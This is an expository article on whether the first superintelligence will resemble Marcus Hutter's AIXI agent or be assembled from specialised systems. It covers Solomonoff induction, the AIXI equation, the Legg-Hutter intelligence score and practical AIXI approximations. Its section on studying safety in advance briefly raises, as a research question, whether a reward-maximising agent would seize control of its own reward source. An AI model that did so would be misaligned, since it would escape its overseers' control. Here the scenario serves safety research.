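# General agents such as AIXI or combinations of special-purpose systems: two predictions about the first superintelligence

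## The question and the terms it needs

A superintelligence is an artificial system that far exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built one, and artificial intelligence (AI) safety researchers disagree about what the first will be like. One prediction, based on mathematics, is that it will descend from a formal model of a general agent, or at least behave like one. The model is usually AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's definition of an agent that learns and acts as well as possible, on average, across every environment that a computer program could simulate. The other prediction, based on engineering practice, is that people will assemble the first superintelligence from many specialised techniques that look nothing like AIXI. Safety research on idealised agents may therefore not apply to it. Commenters contrasted the two predictions in *New forum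 for MIRI research* (2015), a thread on the website LessWrong about a forum that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a safety research organisation, had just opened.

### Special-purpose, general and hybrid systems

A special-purpose system is designed or trained for a single task or a narrow family of tasks. For example, a chess engine may beat every human player and still be unable to play draughts.

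A general agent is a single system that learns and acts across many kinds of task without anyone redesigning it for each. The most familiar example is a person, who learns chess, cooks breakfast and fills in a tax return with the same brain. In *AGI Safety Literature Review*, a survey of safety work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and note that this definition covers humans and machines equally. They also treat generality as a matter of degree, and consider driving a car a more general task than playing chess. "Special-purpose" and "general" are therefore best read as two ends of a scale.

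A hybrid system combines different techniques. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, combines neural networks (programs that learn from data by adjusting a very large number of numerical settings) with a search procedure. The networks suggest moves and judge positions, and the search works out where the moves lead. Whether a system is hybrid is independent of whether it is general, meaning able to handle a wide range of tasks, and AlphaGo is an example of a hybrid that plays only Go.

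Range also separates a superintelligence from a program that is very good at one thing. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is superhuman only in that domain, and *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explicitly excludes both it and AlphaGo from superintelligence. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence; AGI, in the paper's usage, means a system at roughly the level of a median human.) The paper's standard for comparison is a group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about as many people as work in a whole specialised research field, who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably outperform such a group on virtually any problem, in perhaps a tenth of the time. A hypothetical system of this kind could replace an entire field of materials science this year and do equally well at contract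 law or bridge design the next.

The 2010 date limits the tools the humans can use, because better tools make people more capable. Without a limit, a group of humans could match a superintelligence at anything by building one and giving it the task. The threshold is still partly a choice. Genewein and colleagues concede that a system that only matches human experts across a broad range of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence too. This choice affects any prediction about the *first* superintelligence, because the kind of system that first crosses a low threshold may not be the kind that first crosses a high one.

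### Agents, environments and policies

The mathematical side of the dispute takes its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, which is learning to act in ways that earn more of a numerical reward. Nobody tells the learner which action is correct, so it has to find out by trying. In the introduction to their textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) describe a mobile robot that collects rubbish and must decide whether to enter another room or return to its charger. Suppose the robot earns one point for each can and loses fifty if its battery dies. Searching one more room earns points now but may lose the robot fifty later, so it cannot judge an action by its immediate reward alone. It must also sometimes try routes it has no reason yet to prefer, or it will never discover a short cut.

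The environment is whatever receives an agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. For the robot, this is the building, including the rubbish, the charger and the people in it. The boundary between agent and environment can also fall inside a machine. Sutton and Barto describe an agent that only monitors a robot's battery and sends commands to the robot's control system. That agent's environment includes the rest of the robot.

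Where the reward comes from is also a matter of convention. Sutton and Barto have the environment send it, and Genewein and colleagues place the reward function in the environment when they describe AIXI. Murphy's overview of the field, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), instead describes an agent that computes its own reward by comparing its internal state with its goal. The difference is mostly one of notation, but it matters a good deal for the question of whether an agent could tamper with its reward.

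A policy is a rule that gives an agent's next action from everything it has seen and done. The robot's policy might include the instruction to turn back if the charge is below a fifth and the charger was hard to find last time. Murphy writes the whole cycle compactly. At step *t* the agent holds an internal state zₜ, which carries forward what it has kept of its history, and the policy π turns that state into an action:

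aₜ = π(zₜ)

The environment returns an observation oₜ₊₁, and the agent computes its next state zₜ₊₁ from the old state, the action and the observation. Then the cycle repeats. In the simplest case, where each observation reveals the full state *s* of the environment, the agent's aim is a policy that makes the expected total reward as large as possible:

E[R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + …]

Here R(s, a) is the reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, and E is the average over all the ways events might unfold, weighted by probability.

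Sutton and Barto observe that a policy alone is enough to determine how an agent behaves. The policy may be a simple lookup table in one agent and an extensive search in another. If both give the same action in every situation, an observer who sees only the actions cannot tell which agent uses which. This matters for the two predictions because one is partly about what a system does, while the other is about what it consists of.

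### Three questions inside one dispute

The two predictions are less opposed than they look. The claim that a system will *descend* from a formal model is about its history, the claim that it will *behave* like the model is about what it does, and the claim that people will *assemble* it from specialised techniques is about how it is built. The dispute mixes up these three claims, and naming them makes them easier to keep apart.

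The design question is whether the designers worked from a formal model. The evidence is in the history of the system's development, including the developers' papers and notes. If they did not work from one, nothing follows about how the system behaves. Genewein and colleagues compare the theory of AIXI to thermodynamics, which does not immediately yield a recipe for a modern combustion engine. The comparison can be taken a little further than they take it, because thermodynamic limits on efficiency apply to an engine even if its builder has never heard of them.

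The behaviour question is whether the finished system behaves like AIXI. No computer can run AIXI exactly, so the question has to be whether the system resembles it in particular respects, such as working towards reward in situations it has never met, looking for information when it is unsure, and giving up a small gain now for a larger one later. A system could do some of these things and not others. Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so its proper counterpart is a network's architecture together with the training procedure, not the trained network. A trained network has to be compared with an AIXI that has already taken in the same training data.

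The structure question is whether the system is one learner or an assembly of parts. As the battery monitor shows, the number of parts depends on where one draws the boundary. Copies make the question harder. Genewein and colleagues allow that a single superintelligence may consist of millions of instances that interact with the world in parallel. If every instance is a copy of the same trained network, "one learner" and "a crowd of agents" are both reasonable descriptions.

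The answers can differ for the same system, such as a large language model that can call a calculator and a proof checker. The language model is a neural network that has learned from a vast body of text to continue whatever text it receives, and the proof checker is a program that verifies every step of a formally written proof. A user asks whether 2ᵖ − 1 is prime whenever *p* is prime. The model tries small cases until it reaches *p* = 11, which gives 2,047. It uses the calculator for a few divisions and finds that 2,047 = 23 × 89, so the answer is no. The model then writes up the counterexample as a formal proof. The checker rejects the first draft because a step is missing, the model adds the step, and the checker accepts the second draft.

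Suppose also that the developers never considered AIXI. They trained the network to predict text, rewarded it for correct answers, and added the tools because it was unreliable at arithmetic. Then the answer to the design question is no.

The behaviour question stays open. In this episode the system gathered information where it was unsure and corrected itself after a failure, as an agent that maximises reward might do. But on a harder problem it might submit the same faulty proof forty times, and it might be hopeless at running a shop despite being excellent at mathematics. Only its behaviour over many different tasks could settle the question, and the answer might well be yes in some respects and no in others.

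In structure, the system is a hybrid, because it consists of three programs of quite different kinds. But only one of them, the network, learned anything. If we draw the boundary around the network alone, the calculator and the checker become part of its environment, just as the rest of the robot is part of the battery monitor's environment. The system is then a single learner that uses tools. Believers in either prediction could therefore count this system as a success, because they would be answering different questions.

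Other combinations of answers are also possible. Everitt and colleagues raise the possibility that a system made entirely of specialised tools could acquire the properties of an agent as a whole, even though no single component has them. Such a system would be an assembly but would behave more like AIXI. A network that only labels photographs, by contrast, is a single learner that does not plan or pursue anything. Showing that a system is an assembly therefore does not establish that it will behave unlike AIXI, and agent-like behaviour does not establish what the system was developed from.

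### What researchers can study in advance

The answers matter for safety because they determine which properties of future systems researchers can study before those systems exist. Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014), in *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence*, describe the ordinary methods of safety engineering as mostly a combination of testing and formal methods (mathematical proofs that a system meets its specification). They object that both apply only to particular systems that someone has already built. As a complement, they propose taking a broad class of possible agents, such as all those that learn by reinforcement, and working out from its mathematical structure what its members would do. For instance, researchers can ask whether an agent that maximises reward would seize control of the source of its reward if it had the chance. This question is precise enough to study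 without a machine. Muehlhauser and Hibbard think such work is worthwhile even if approximating AIXI turns out to be the wrong way to build AI.

Whether it is worthwhile depends mainly on the behaviour question. A theorem about agents that plan far ahead to maximise reward applies to any system that does so, regardless of who designed it or how many parts it has, but may not apply to a system that doesn't plan this way. The system has to resemble those agents in the respects that the theorem assumes.

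The design also affects how people can learn which theorems apply to the system. If engineers start from a formal model, its proofs might hold for the finished system, as long as their approximations respect the proofs' assumptions. Engineers who start from whatever works have no such proofs, so someone has to observe the finished system to find out which theorems apply.

If the first superintelligence is an assembly in which neither the whole nor any part acts as an agent, the useful work to do in advance is more specific to its components. Researchers could examine what each kind of component does, what passes between components, and which can act on the world without a person's approval. This may not be enough, because inspecting the parts one by one could miss a property that belongs only to the whole, a possibility that Everitt and colleagues raise.

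Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can only guess at the technology, algorithms and structure of a future AGI, and that even a full blueprint might leave its behaviour hard to predict. They still think some abstract predictions are possible, and they defend the effort as a precaution, like putting up earthquake-safe buildings in a city where an earthquake is fairly unlikely. A sceptic can accept the need for precaution and still doubt that idealised agents are the right thing to study. The sceptic then has to find something else to study early enough, because no one can test a superintelligence before it exists.

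## AIXI: a formal definition of the best general agent, 1964 to 2007

Unlimited computing power would not by itself solve artificial intelligence. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, observes that it would make perfect chess easy, since a program could examine every possible game, but would not do the same for driving a car, since nobody has stated exactly what a good driver has to compute. AIXI is his attempt to state what an agent has to compute for all tasks at once, regardless of how much computing power that would take. It combines a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964 with a rule for choosing actions that Hutter added in 2000.

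### Solomonoff's method of prediction

Many rules fit any finite run of data. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives the example of the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, as it might appear in an intelligence test. Most people expect 10 next, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and its next value is 58. People answer 10 because "add two each time" is simpler, a preference known as Occam's razor.

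Solomonoff's method turns this preference into arithmetic. Each hypothesis is a computer program that prints a sequence, and the measure of its simplicity is its length in bits. The length of the shortest program that prints a given string *x* is the string's Kolmogorov complexity, after Andrei Kolmogorov, who proposed it in 1965:

K(x) = min { ℓ(p) : U(p) = x }

Here *p* is a program, ℓ(p) is its length in bits, and U is a universal computer, one that can run any program. A string of a trillion zeros has a very low complexity, because a short loop prints it. A record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a trillion bits, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it. Changing U changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates from one computer to the other, but this can matter a good deal when there is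 little data.

Solomonoff did not bet everything on the shortest program. He kept every program that fits the data and weighted each by its length. To see where the weights come from, imagine feeding U a program made of fair coin tosses. The chance that the tosses spell out one particular 10-bit program is 1 in 1,024, and every extra bit halves the chance. The universal prior gives a string *x* the total chance that the computer's output begins with *x*:

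ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over every program *p* whose output begins with *x*

(The sum leaves out programs with superfluous bits at the end, so the weights cannot add up to more than 1.)

The probability that the next bit after *x* is a 1 is the ratio of two of these sums, ξ(x1)/ξ(x), which is the share of the surviving weight that belongs to programs that print a 1 next. This is a case of Bayesian updating, which multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability it assigned to the observed outcome, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. A program that prints a definite sequence assigned the observed bit a probability of either 1 or 0, so it is either kept or eliminated. The whole procedure is called Solomonoff induction.

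### The error bound

In 1978 Solomonoff proved that the method learns quickly, in terms of the amount of data it needs. Suppose that some computable process μ, unknown to the predictor, produces a sequence of bits. The process may be random, as long as a program can compute its probabilities. Write μₜ for the true probability that bit *t* is a 0, given the bits before it, and ξₜ for the probability that Solomonoff induction gives. Then

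Σₜ E[(ξₜ − μₜ)²] ≤ ½ K(μ) ln 2

where E is the average over the sequences that the process might produce, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. (Hutter states the bound up to a constant that does not depend on the process; the figures here leave it out.) For a 100-bit source, the right-hand side is 50 × 0.693, or about 35.

That total covers an infinite sequence, so the errors must shrink towards zero. A prediction that is off by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the total, so the expected number of predictions that are off by 0.1 or more is at most about 3,500 over the whole sequence.

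The bound allows the errors to happen at any time. For example, a source might print a million zeros and then switch to fair coin tosses. Its program is short, because "a million" is a short number to write down, but after a million zeros the predictor will give another zero a probability close to one when the true probability is one half. A small error also does not mean that the predictor can tell what comes next. The best possible prediction for a fair coin is one half, and half of the predictor's guesses will still be wrong. The theorem also assumes that predictions do not affect the data, just as a weather forecast does not change the weather. An agent's actions do change what it will observe.

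### Adding actions and rewards

Hutter introduced AIXI in a 2000 technical report, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, and described it fully in a 2005 book. The hypotheses are still programs, but each program is now a possible model of the entire environment. It receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards.

In cycle *k* the agent sends an action aₖ and the environment replies with an observation oₖ and a reward rₖ. (Hutter gives the reply the same number as the action, while in Murphy's notation the number has already moved on by one.) AIXI's choice in cycle *k* is

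aₖ = arg max_{aₖ} Σ_{oₖrₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{oₘrₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) · Σ_{q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ} 2^(−ℓ(q))

The braces after each operator show what it ranges over. The equation is easiest to read from the right.

The letter *q* stands for a program that might be the environment. The condition U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ selects the programs that output exactly the observations and rewards o₁r₁ to oₘrₘ when given the actions a₁ to aₘ. Everything before cycle *k* has already happened, so a program counts only if it reproduces the agent's whole history. Each such program has weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), as in Solomonoff's prior, and the sum of these weights measures how plausible one possible future is.

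The bracket (rₖ + … + rₘ) is the total reward in that future, where *m* is the last cycle for which the agent plans. To its left, sums and maxima alternate. Each Σ sums over every reply the environment might give, and each max assumes that the agent will take the best action after seeing the reply. The "arg max" at the far left returns the best action rather than its value. The weights need no rescaling, because dividing them all by the same number would not change which action is best.

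The equation contains no facts about chess, cars or language. A user still has to choose the computer U, the sets of possible actions and observations, and the planning limit *m*. Hutter considers only the choice of *m* to have a serious effect.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) defines AIXI more compactly. It combines all the candidate environments into one mixture, according to their prior weights, and defines AIXI as the best policy in that mixture. The candidate environments may respond at random, with stated probabilities, which makes the method easier to follow by hand.

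### A worked example

Suppose that an agent faces a machine with a lamp and two levers, and that only two programs fit everything it has seen so far. (AIXI's real sum contains infinitely many.) Program A is 10 bits long and program B is 13. Their prior weights are 2⁻¹⁰ and 2⁻¹³, which stand at 8 to 1, so the agent gives A a probability of 8/9 and B a probability of 1/9. The programs differ about what comes next:

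| | Program A (10 bits) | Program B (13 bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the lamp lights | 1/16 | 1 |
| Reward for the left lever | 6 | 0 |
| Reward for the right lever | 1 | 4 |

If the agent had to pull a lever immediately, it would pull the left one, which would be worth 8/9 × 6 + 1/9 × 0 = 5.33 on average. The right one would be worth 8/9 × 1 + 1/9 × 4 = 1.33.

Now the lamp lights. A gave this a probability of 1/16, so its weight falls from 8 to 8 × 1/16 = ½. B gave it a probability of 1, so its weight stays at 1. The weights are now in the ratio 1 to 2, which makes the probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. The left lever is worth 1/3 × 6 = 2 and the right lever is worth 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 4 = 3, so the agent pulls the right. This one observation has outweighed A's three-bit advantage in simplicity. If A had given the lamp no chance of lighting, its weight would have fallen to zero.

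A third lever shows why the maxima sit inside the sums. Suppose it gives a reward of 3.5 under both programs. With one pull left, the agent chooses it, since the right lever averages only 3. With two pulls left, pulling the third lever twice gives 7. But if the agent starts with the right lever, the reward reveals which program is true. A reward of 1 means A, so the agent switches to the left lever and ends with 7. A reward of 4 means B, so it pulls the right lever again and ends with 8. The average is 1/3 × 7 + 2/3 × 8 = 7.67, compared with 6.67 for starting with the left lever. The agent therefore starts with the right lever, giving up half a point on average on the first pull because what it learns raises its expected total.

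AIXI explores without an added rule for exploration, and only as long as the knowledge gained is expected to increase its reward. Genewein and colleagues contrast this with agents that receive a bonus for anything novel.

### In what sense AIXI is optimal

AIXI has the highest expected total reward when averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. Genewein and colleagues call this the precise sense in which AIXI is optimal, and note that it does not achieve the highest reward in every individual environment. The result holds almost by definition, because AIXI is defined to choose the actions with the highest average reward, so how impressive the result is depends on how good the weights are.

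The best choice on average can be fatal in a particular case. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes, asks "Yes or no?" about each, and gives the player the note for answering yes. After a dozen rounds any sensible player says yes every time, but the questioner plans to shoot anyone who says yes in the thirteenth. A less intelligent player who never noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter still count yes as the intelligent answer, given what the player knew.

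Sometimes no agent can know in advance which action is right. Hutter describes two environments in which the first action leads permanently to heaven, where every reward is 1, or to hell, where every reward is 0. The action that leads to heaven in one environment leads to hell in the other, so whatever an agent does first, it ends up in hell in one of them. A predictor can recover from a mistake because the next bit arrives regardless of what it predicted, but an agent's mistake may be permanent.

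Even where mistakes are reversible, acting can be far harder than predicting. Another of Hutter's examples works like a combination lock, in which only one code earns a reward. If the code is 100 random bits, there are about 10³⁰ possibilities, and an unlucky agent has to try nearly all of them. For prediction, a 100-bit source meant a total squared error of about 35. The error bound for prediction grows in proportion to K, while the number of mistakes in the lock example grows like 2 to the power K. Hutter concludes that no useful bound for agents can depend on K alone. He does not consider this a flaw in AIXI, because the same limit applies to any agent that does not already know the answer.

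Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Many policies could still beat it in some environments. In the 2003 article, he also says he expects a stronger claim to be true, that AIXI is "universally optimal", and he spends much of the article trying to define exactly what that means.

By 2007, Legg and Hutter were making a bolder claim, that AIXI converges to optimal performance in any environment where a general agent can do so. Hutter's earlier account was narrower. If a single policy eventually earns the best possible average reward in every environment of some class, then so does an agent built like AIXI but with only that class as its hypotheses. This result covers repeated games, prediction and many standard learning problems. But the agent's hypotheses change with the class, while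 AIXI's are fixed.

Kim and Lee report that Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that no deterministic policy, including AIXI, is guaranteed to come close to the best achievable value in the long run in every environment. With values scaled from 0 to 1, "close" means within any margin smaller than 0.25. The result fits the lever example, since an agent that stops exploring because it wrongly expects no further gain will never discover its mistake.

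### The Legg-Hutter score

If AIXI is the agent that maximises a certain average, the same average can serve as a score for any other agent. Legg and Hutter proposed this in 2007 as a definition of machine intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ_{μ∈E} 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Υ(π) is the score of the policy π. E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1, and V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of π in the environment μ. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit in the environment's shortest description. The cap on total reward keeps even an endless sum of rewards finite, so the definition needs no planning limit.

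Legg and Hutter check the formula against agents whose ranking by intelligence seems clear. An agent that acts at random scores very low because it cannot exploit even the simplest pattern. A simple learner that keeps a table of which action earned the most reward after each observation scores higher, and an agent that plans two steps ahead scores higher still. In one example, a playground slide gives a small reward for resting at the bottom, none for climbing and a much larger one for sliding down. The table learner mostly rests, while the planner climbs in order to slide down.

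Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, ranks below the table learner. If the shortest program for the game of chess were 1,000 bits long, for example, perfect play could add at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to the score, and Deep Blue earns little anywhere else. Legg and Hutter remark that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if someone changed the rules, while Deep Blue would be useless until people had reworked it. But they think some learning algorithms might score higher than a person, because much of the brain is specialised for human senses.

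The score depends on how well an agent performs across many environments, not on how it works inside. Legg and Hutter would accept an absurdly large lookup table as intelligent if it performed well enough. They say that a computer with only a collection of algorithms for the usual types of IQ question might get a respectable IQ and be next to useless at anything else. By their formula, though, the problem is the collection's narrow range. A collection of special-purpose systems that covered enough environments would score as highly as a single learner with the same results. A high score therefore shows that an agent performs well across many environments, but not whether it is a single learner or a collection.

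The weights are the most disputed part of the definition. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the formula. Different weights would change the ranking of agents, including which one comes first.

According to the "no free lunch" theorems, no method beats any other when results are averaged over all possible problems with equal weight. Some critics concluded from this that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorems do not apply to their definition, because its weights are unequal. Since equal weights would rank no agent above another, anyone who gives up Occam's razor must defend some other unequal weights or judge agents by something other than an average.

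### Why no computer can run AIXI

AIXI and the score both depend on quantities that no program can compute. Legg and Hutter attribute this to Kolmogorov complexity (K), and a short argument by contradiction shows that no program can compute K.

Suppose a 50,000-bit routine could compute K(x) for every string *x*. A programmer could then add a loop that goes through all strings in order and prints the first whose complexity is more than a million bits. Such a string must exist, because there are only finitely many programs of a million bits or fewer. But the loop and the number "one million" add very little to the routine, so the whole program might be 51,000 bits long. It would print a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print. The routine therefore cannot exist. The same argument rules out longer routines, since the programmer can always put a larger number in the loop.

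A computer can approximate K from above by running all the short programs in parallel and recording the shortest one that has printed *x* so far. But a shorter program may still be running, and no general method can determine whether it will eventually print *x* or run forever.

A similar argument, using Solomonoff induction's own error bound, shows that it is uncomputable. If a computer could run it, a program could compute the predictor's forecast at each step and print whichever bit had the lower predicted probability. The resulting sequence would be computable, so by the error bound the predictor would eventually have to assign each correct bit a probability close to one. But the program always prints a bit whose predicted probability is at most one half, which is a contradiction. The same construction works against any computable predictor, so no computable predictor can learn every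 computable sequence.

AIXI's hypotheses include only computable environments, and AIXI itself is not computable. Genewein and colleagues explain that it therefore cannot represent itself, or another AIXI, as part of the world.

Legg and Hutter add that even if K were computable, calculating the expected rewards exactly would be infeasible. Hutter's 2003 article already contains a version of AIXI with limits on time and program length, but its running time grows exponentially with the permitted length. A computer can also approach the value of the score only in the limit, and Legg and Veness acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that this makes it hard to build a practical test.

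### What Hutter and Legg claimed for real machines

In his 2003 article, Hutter suggests that AIXI might serve as a standard, and even as the definition of unbiased intelligence. He also hopes that researchers will derive practical models from it by narrowing its hypotheses. He had a precedent in statistics, where the principle of minimum description length (choosing the model that gives the shortest total description of the data) is a scaled-down form of universal induction.

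Hutter writes that AIXI would solve AI if it ran in a reasonable time, but that in practice he has moved the problem to a different level. He claims to have reduced AI to questions about computation, which he admits are very hard themselves.

Hutter expected a practical agent based on AIXI to be at least partly a combination of special-purpose methods. He notes that many AI researchers believe intelligence comes from combining enough methods and explicit knowledge in the right way. He disagrees in theory, because AIXI is simple and seems to serve every need, but he partly agrees in practice. He recommends that designers build in special-purpose algorithms from the beginning, "probably many of them", to simplify the agent's inputs and outputs. A robot also needs some built-in abilities, since its battery may die before it has learned to recharge.

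Near the end of the article, Hutter raises a doubt that he calls more serious than the argument that physics might not be computable. Evolution has had enormous computing power, and may have stored something in human genes that guides reasoning and that no short algorithm could rediscover in reasonable time. Intelligence would then be complicated, and nobody could derive an efficient algorithm from a simple definition. Hutter does not say that he expects this.

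Legg and Hutter claim less about how to build a general agent. Their stated goal is to build powerful and flexible machines, and they want a scale for comparing new algorithms, but they give no design for a machine that would score well. The next task they set is to turn their definition into a workable test.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein et al., 2026), which both men co-wrote, argues that the theory of universal AI is arguably not the main driver of modern AI development, and that engineers may build a practical superintelligence before anyone has connected the theory to the practice of deep learning.

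## Attempts to compute AIXI, and what limited them, 2002 to 2015

No program can compute AIXI's choices exactly, but Hutter notes that some algorithm can keep improving its approximation and will eventually settle on AIXI's action. It converges extremely slowly, and nobody could ever be sure that it had finished. An agent that has to act on time must therefore use a simplified version of AIXI.

### AIXItl: limits on length and time

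Hutter's own computable version, AIXItl, considers only programs at most *l* bits long and lets each run for at most time *t* per cycle. These programs are candidate policies, whereas the programs in AIXI's equation are candidate environments. In each cycle, every program outputs an action and an estimate of its future reward, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate.

A program with inflated estimates would always be chosen, so AIXItl admits a program only if it has found a proof that the program's estimates never exceed the true value. Before its first action, it searches once for such proofs, up to a fixed length.

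AI researchers generally assume that some program of moderate length and speed could behave intelligently. If such a program fits within AIXItl's length and time limits and a short enough proof exists for it, AIXItl will do at least as well, even if nobody has found the program or understands how it works.

Hutter had already outlined this scheme in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. A second report from 2000, *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, gives the time per cycle as growing like t × 2ˡ, because AIXItl may have to run every program within the limits. If l is 100 bits, about the length of twelve typed characters, there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ programs of that length. A computer that ran a billion of them every second would need 40 trillion years to choose one action, nearly 3,000 times the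 age of the universe. A computer a thousand times faster could handle programs only ten bits longer in the same time. The time needed to search for proofs also grows exponentially with the permitted proof length.

### Legg's theorem: general predictors cannot be simple

AIXItl relies on brute force, and a cleverer program might be as general without wasting so much computation. Legg (2006) examined this possibility for prediction in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, asking whether a computable predictor could be both simple and very general, as Solomonoff induction would be if it were computable. He allowed the predictor unlimited time and data, and counted it as having learned a sequence if it predicted every bit correctly from some point on.

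Legg measured the length of the program that defeats a computable predictor by printing the opposite of each forecast. It consists of the predictor plus a few fixed instructions. If the predictor takes 1,000 bits and the instructions take 50, then some sequence with a complexity of at most 1,050 bits will defeat it forever. A predictor *p* that learns every sequence of complexity up to *n* must therefore be about that complex itself:

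K(p) > n − c

Here *c* is a constant that does not depend on *n*. Random guesses do not get around the theorem, because they do no better than chance against such a program.

A predictor need not be much more complex than this. Legg describes one that stores a single number, the count of programs of *n* bits or fewer that print forever. It runs all programs of that length in parallel until that many have printed one bit more than it has received, then predicts with one that matches the data. For n = 1,000 the count takes about 1,021 bits, so the predictor is only slightly more complex than the sequences it can learn.

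The theorem rules out a simple predictor that learns all sequences up to a high complexity, but simple predictors can still learn some very complex ones. For example, a program that always predicts 0 will eventually succeed on a million random bits followed by endless zeros. Legg extends the theorem's conclusion to reinforcement learning, since an agent has to predict reward to pursue it.

Legg also proved that, beyond a complexity he puts at around 1,000 bits, no consistent formal system can prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence up to that complexity. If such proofs existed, a short program could search for one and print the predictor it concerned. The program would then be a short description of that predictor, which is impossible because predictors this general have no short description. Legg infers that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly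 experimental. This supports the engineers' side of the design question, because developers of a very general system may have to find out what works by trying it.

The theorem still leaves room for a short, powerful algorithm, because the sequences that force a predictor to be complex are, in Legg's words, "practically impossible to compute". He shows that one short predictor is enough for every sequence whose *n*th bit takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute, once *n* is large enough. After *n* bits of data, it runs all programs of up to *n* bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each and uses the first one that fits the data to predict the next bit. A short algorithm could therefore learn everything that a real agent is likely to meet, given enough time, but after only 100 bits of data this one might need 2²⁰², or about 6 × 10⁶⁰, steps for its next prediction.

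Legg suggests restricting both the sequences and the predictors, and asking how quickly a predictor learns as well as whether it does. Any practical agent needs some restriction of this kind.

### The Monte Carlo approximation

In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009, published in a journal in 2011), Veness, Ng, Hutter and colleagues built what they describe as the first computationally feasible approximation to AIXI. They split AIXI's equation into a learning part (the weighted sum over programs) and a planning part (the alternating sums and maxima), and replaced each with a fast algorithm.

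For learning they adapted context tree weighting, an existing method for predicting bits. Its hypotheses are small trees instead of arbitrary programs. A tree sorts the recent past into contexts and keeps a separate probability for each. One tree might have three contexts: the last bit was 1, the last two bits were 00, or the last two were 10. If *a* zeros and *b* ones have followed a context so far, the probability that the next bit is a 1 is

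(b + ½) / (a + b + 1)

After three zeros and a single one, this gives 1.5/5 = 0.3. A tree's prior weight halves with each extra bit in its description, as a program's weight does in AIXI, so the method keeps AIXI's preference for simplicity.

The number of possible trees grows enormously with depth. There are 458,330 trees that use at most the last five bits. Context tree weighting averages over all of them exactly, without listing them. It keeps counts at every node of one large tree and works from the leaves to the root:

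P(node) = ½ P(counts at this node) + ½ P(left branch) × P(right branch)

The first half covers all the trees that stop at this node, and the second half covers those that branch further. A new bit changes the counts along only one path, which has six nodes when the depth is five. Veness and colleagues also included the agent's actions in the input, so that the predictions depend on what the agent does.

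The agent planned with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures instead of examining them all. In its version of Pac-Man, the agent has four actions and can receive 65,536 different observations after each. An exact search four moves ahead would have to consider 2⁷², or about 5 × 10²¹, futures, even ignoring the rewards, whereas the agent sampled 500.

Each sample starts from the present. At each step, the search picks the action with the highest estimated reward plus a bonus for actions it has rarely tried at that point, then draws the environment's response from the learned predictor. Beyond the part of the tree it has already built, it picks actions at random until it reaches the planning limit. It then averages the total reward into its estimates for every point along the path. With enough samples, the estimates converge to the values that exact planning with the same predictor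 would give.

Judged by the design question, this agent is a direct descendant of AIXI. It also combines two quite different algorithms that both existed before anyone applied them to AIXI.

### What the agent learned

The agent started each problem without knowing the rules. Veness and colleagues changed some settings between problems, such as how far ahead to search. In two of the mazes every observation is identical, so the agent has to work out where it is from what it has tried. In the cheese maze it senses only the walls around it. In "tiger" it chooses between two doors, one with gold behind it and one with a tiger, and can accept a small penalty to listen first. The extended version adds a chair, and the agent can hear the tiger only while seated but must stand up to open a door. Kuhn poker is a two-player game with three cards.

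The table shows how much experience and search the agent needed to play optimally or almost optimally on an ordinary workstation of the time.

| Problem | Moves of experience | Sampled futures per move | Seconds per move | Average reward per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-cell maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
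| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 |
| Extended tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 |
| Rock-paper-scissors, biased opponent | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Noughts and crosses, random opponent | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

Two of the rewards can be checked against an upper limit. In Kuhn poker, the agent's best possible average against a perfect opponent is 1/18, or 0.056 a round. In noughts and crosses, a win is worth 2 and takes at least three moves, so no player could average more than 0.67 a move. The agent had learned both games, but it needed half a million moves for one and five million for the other.

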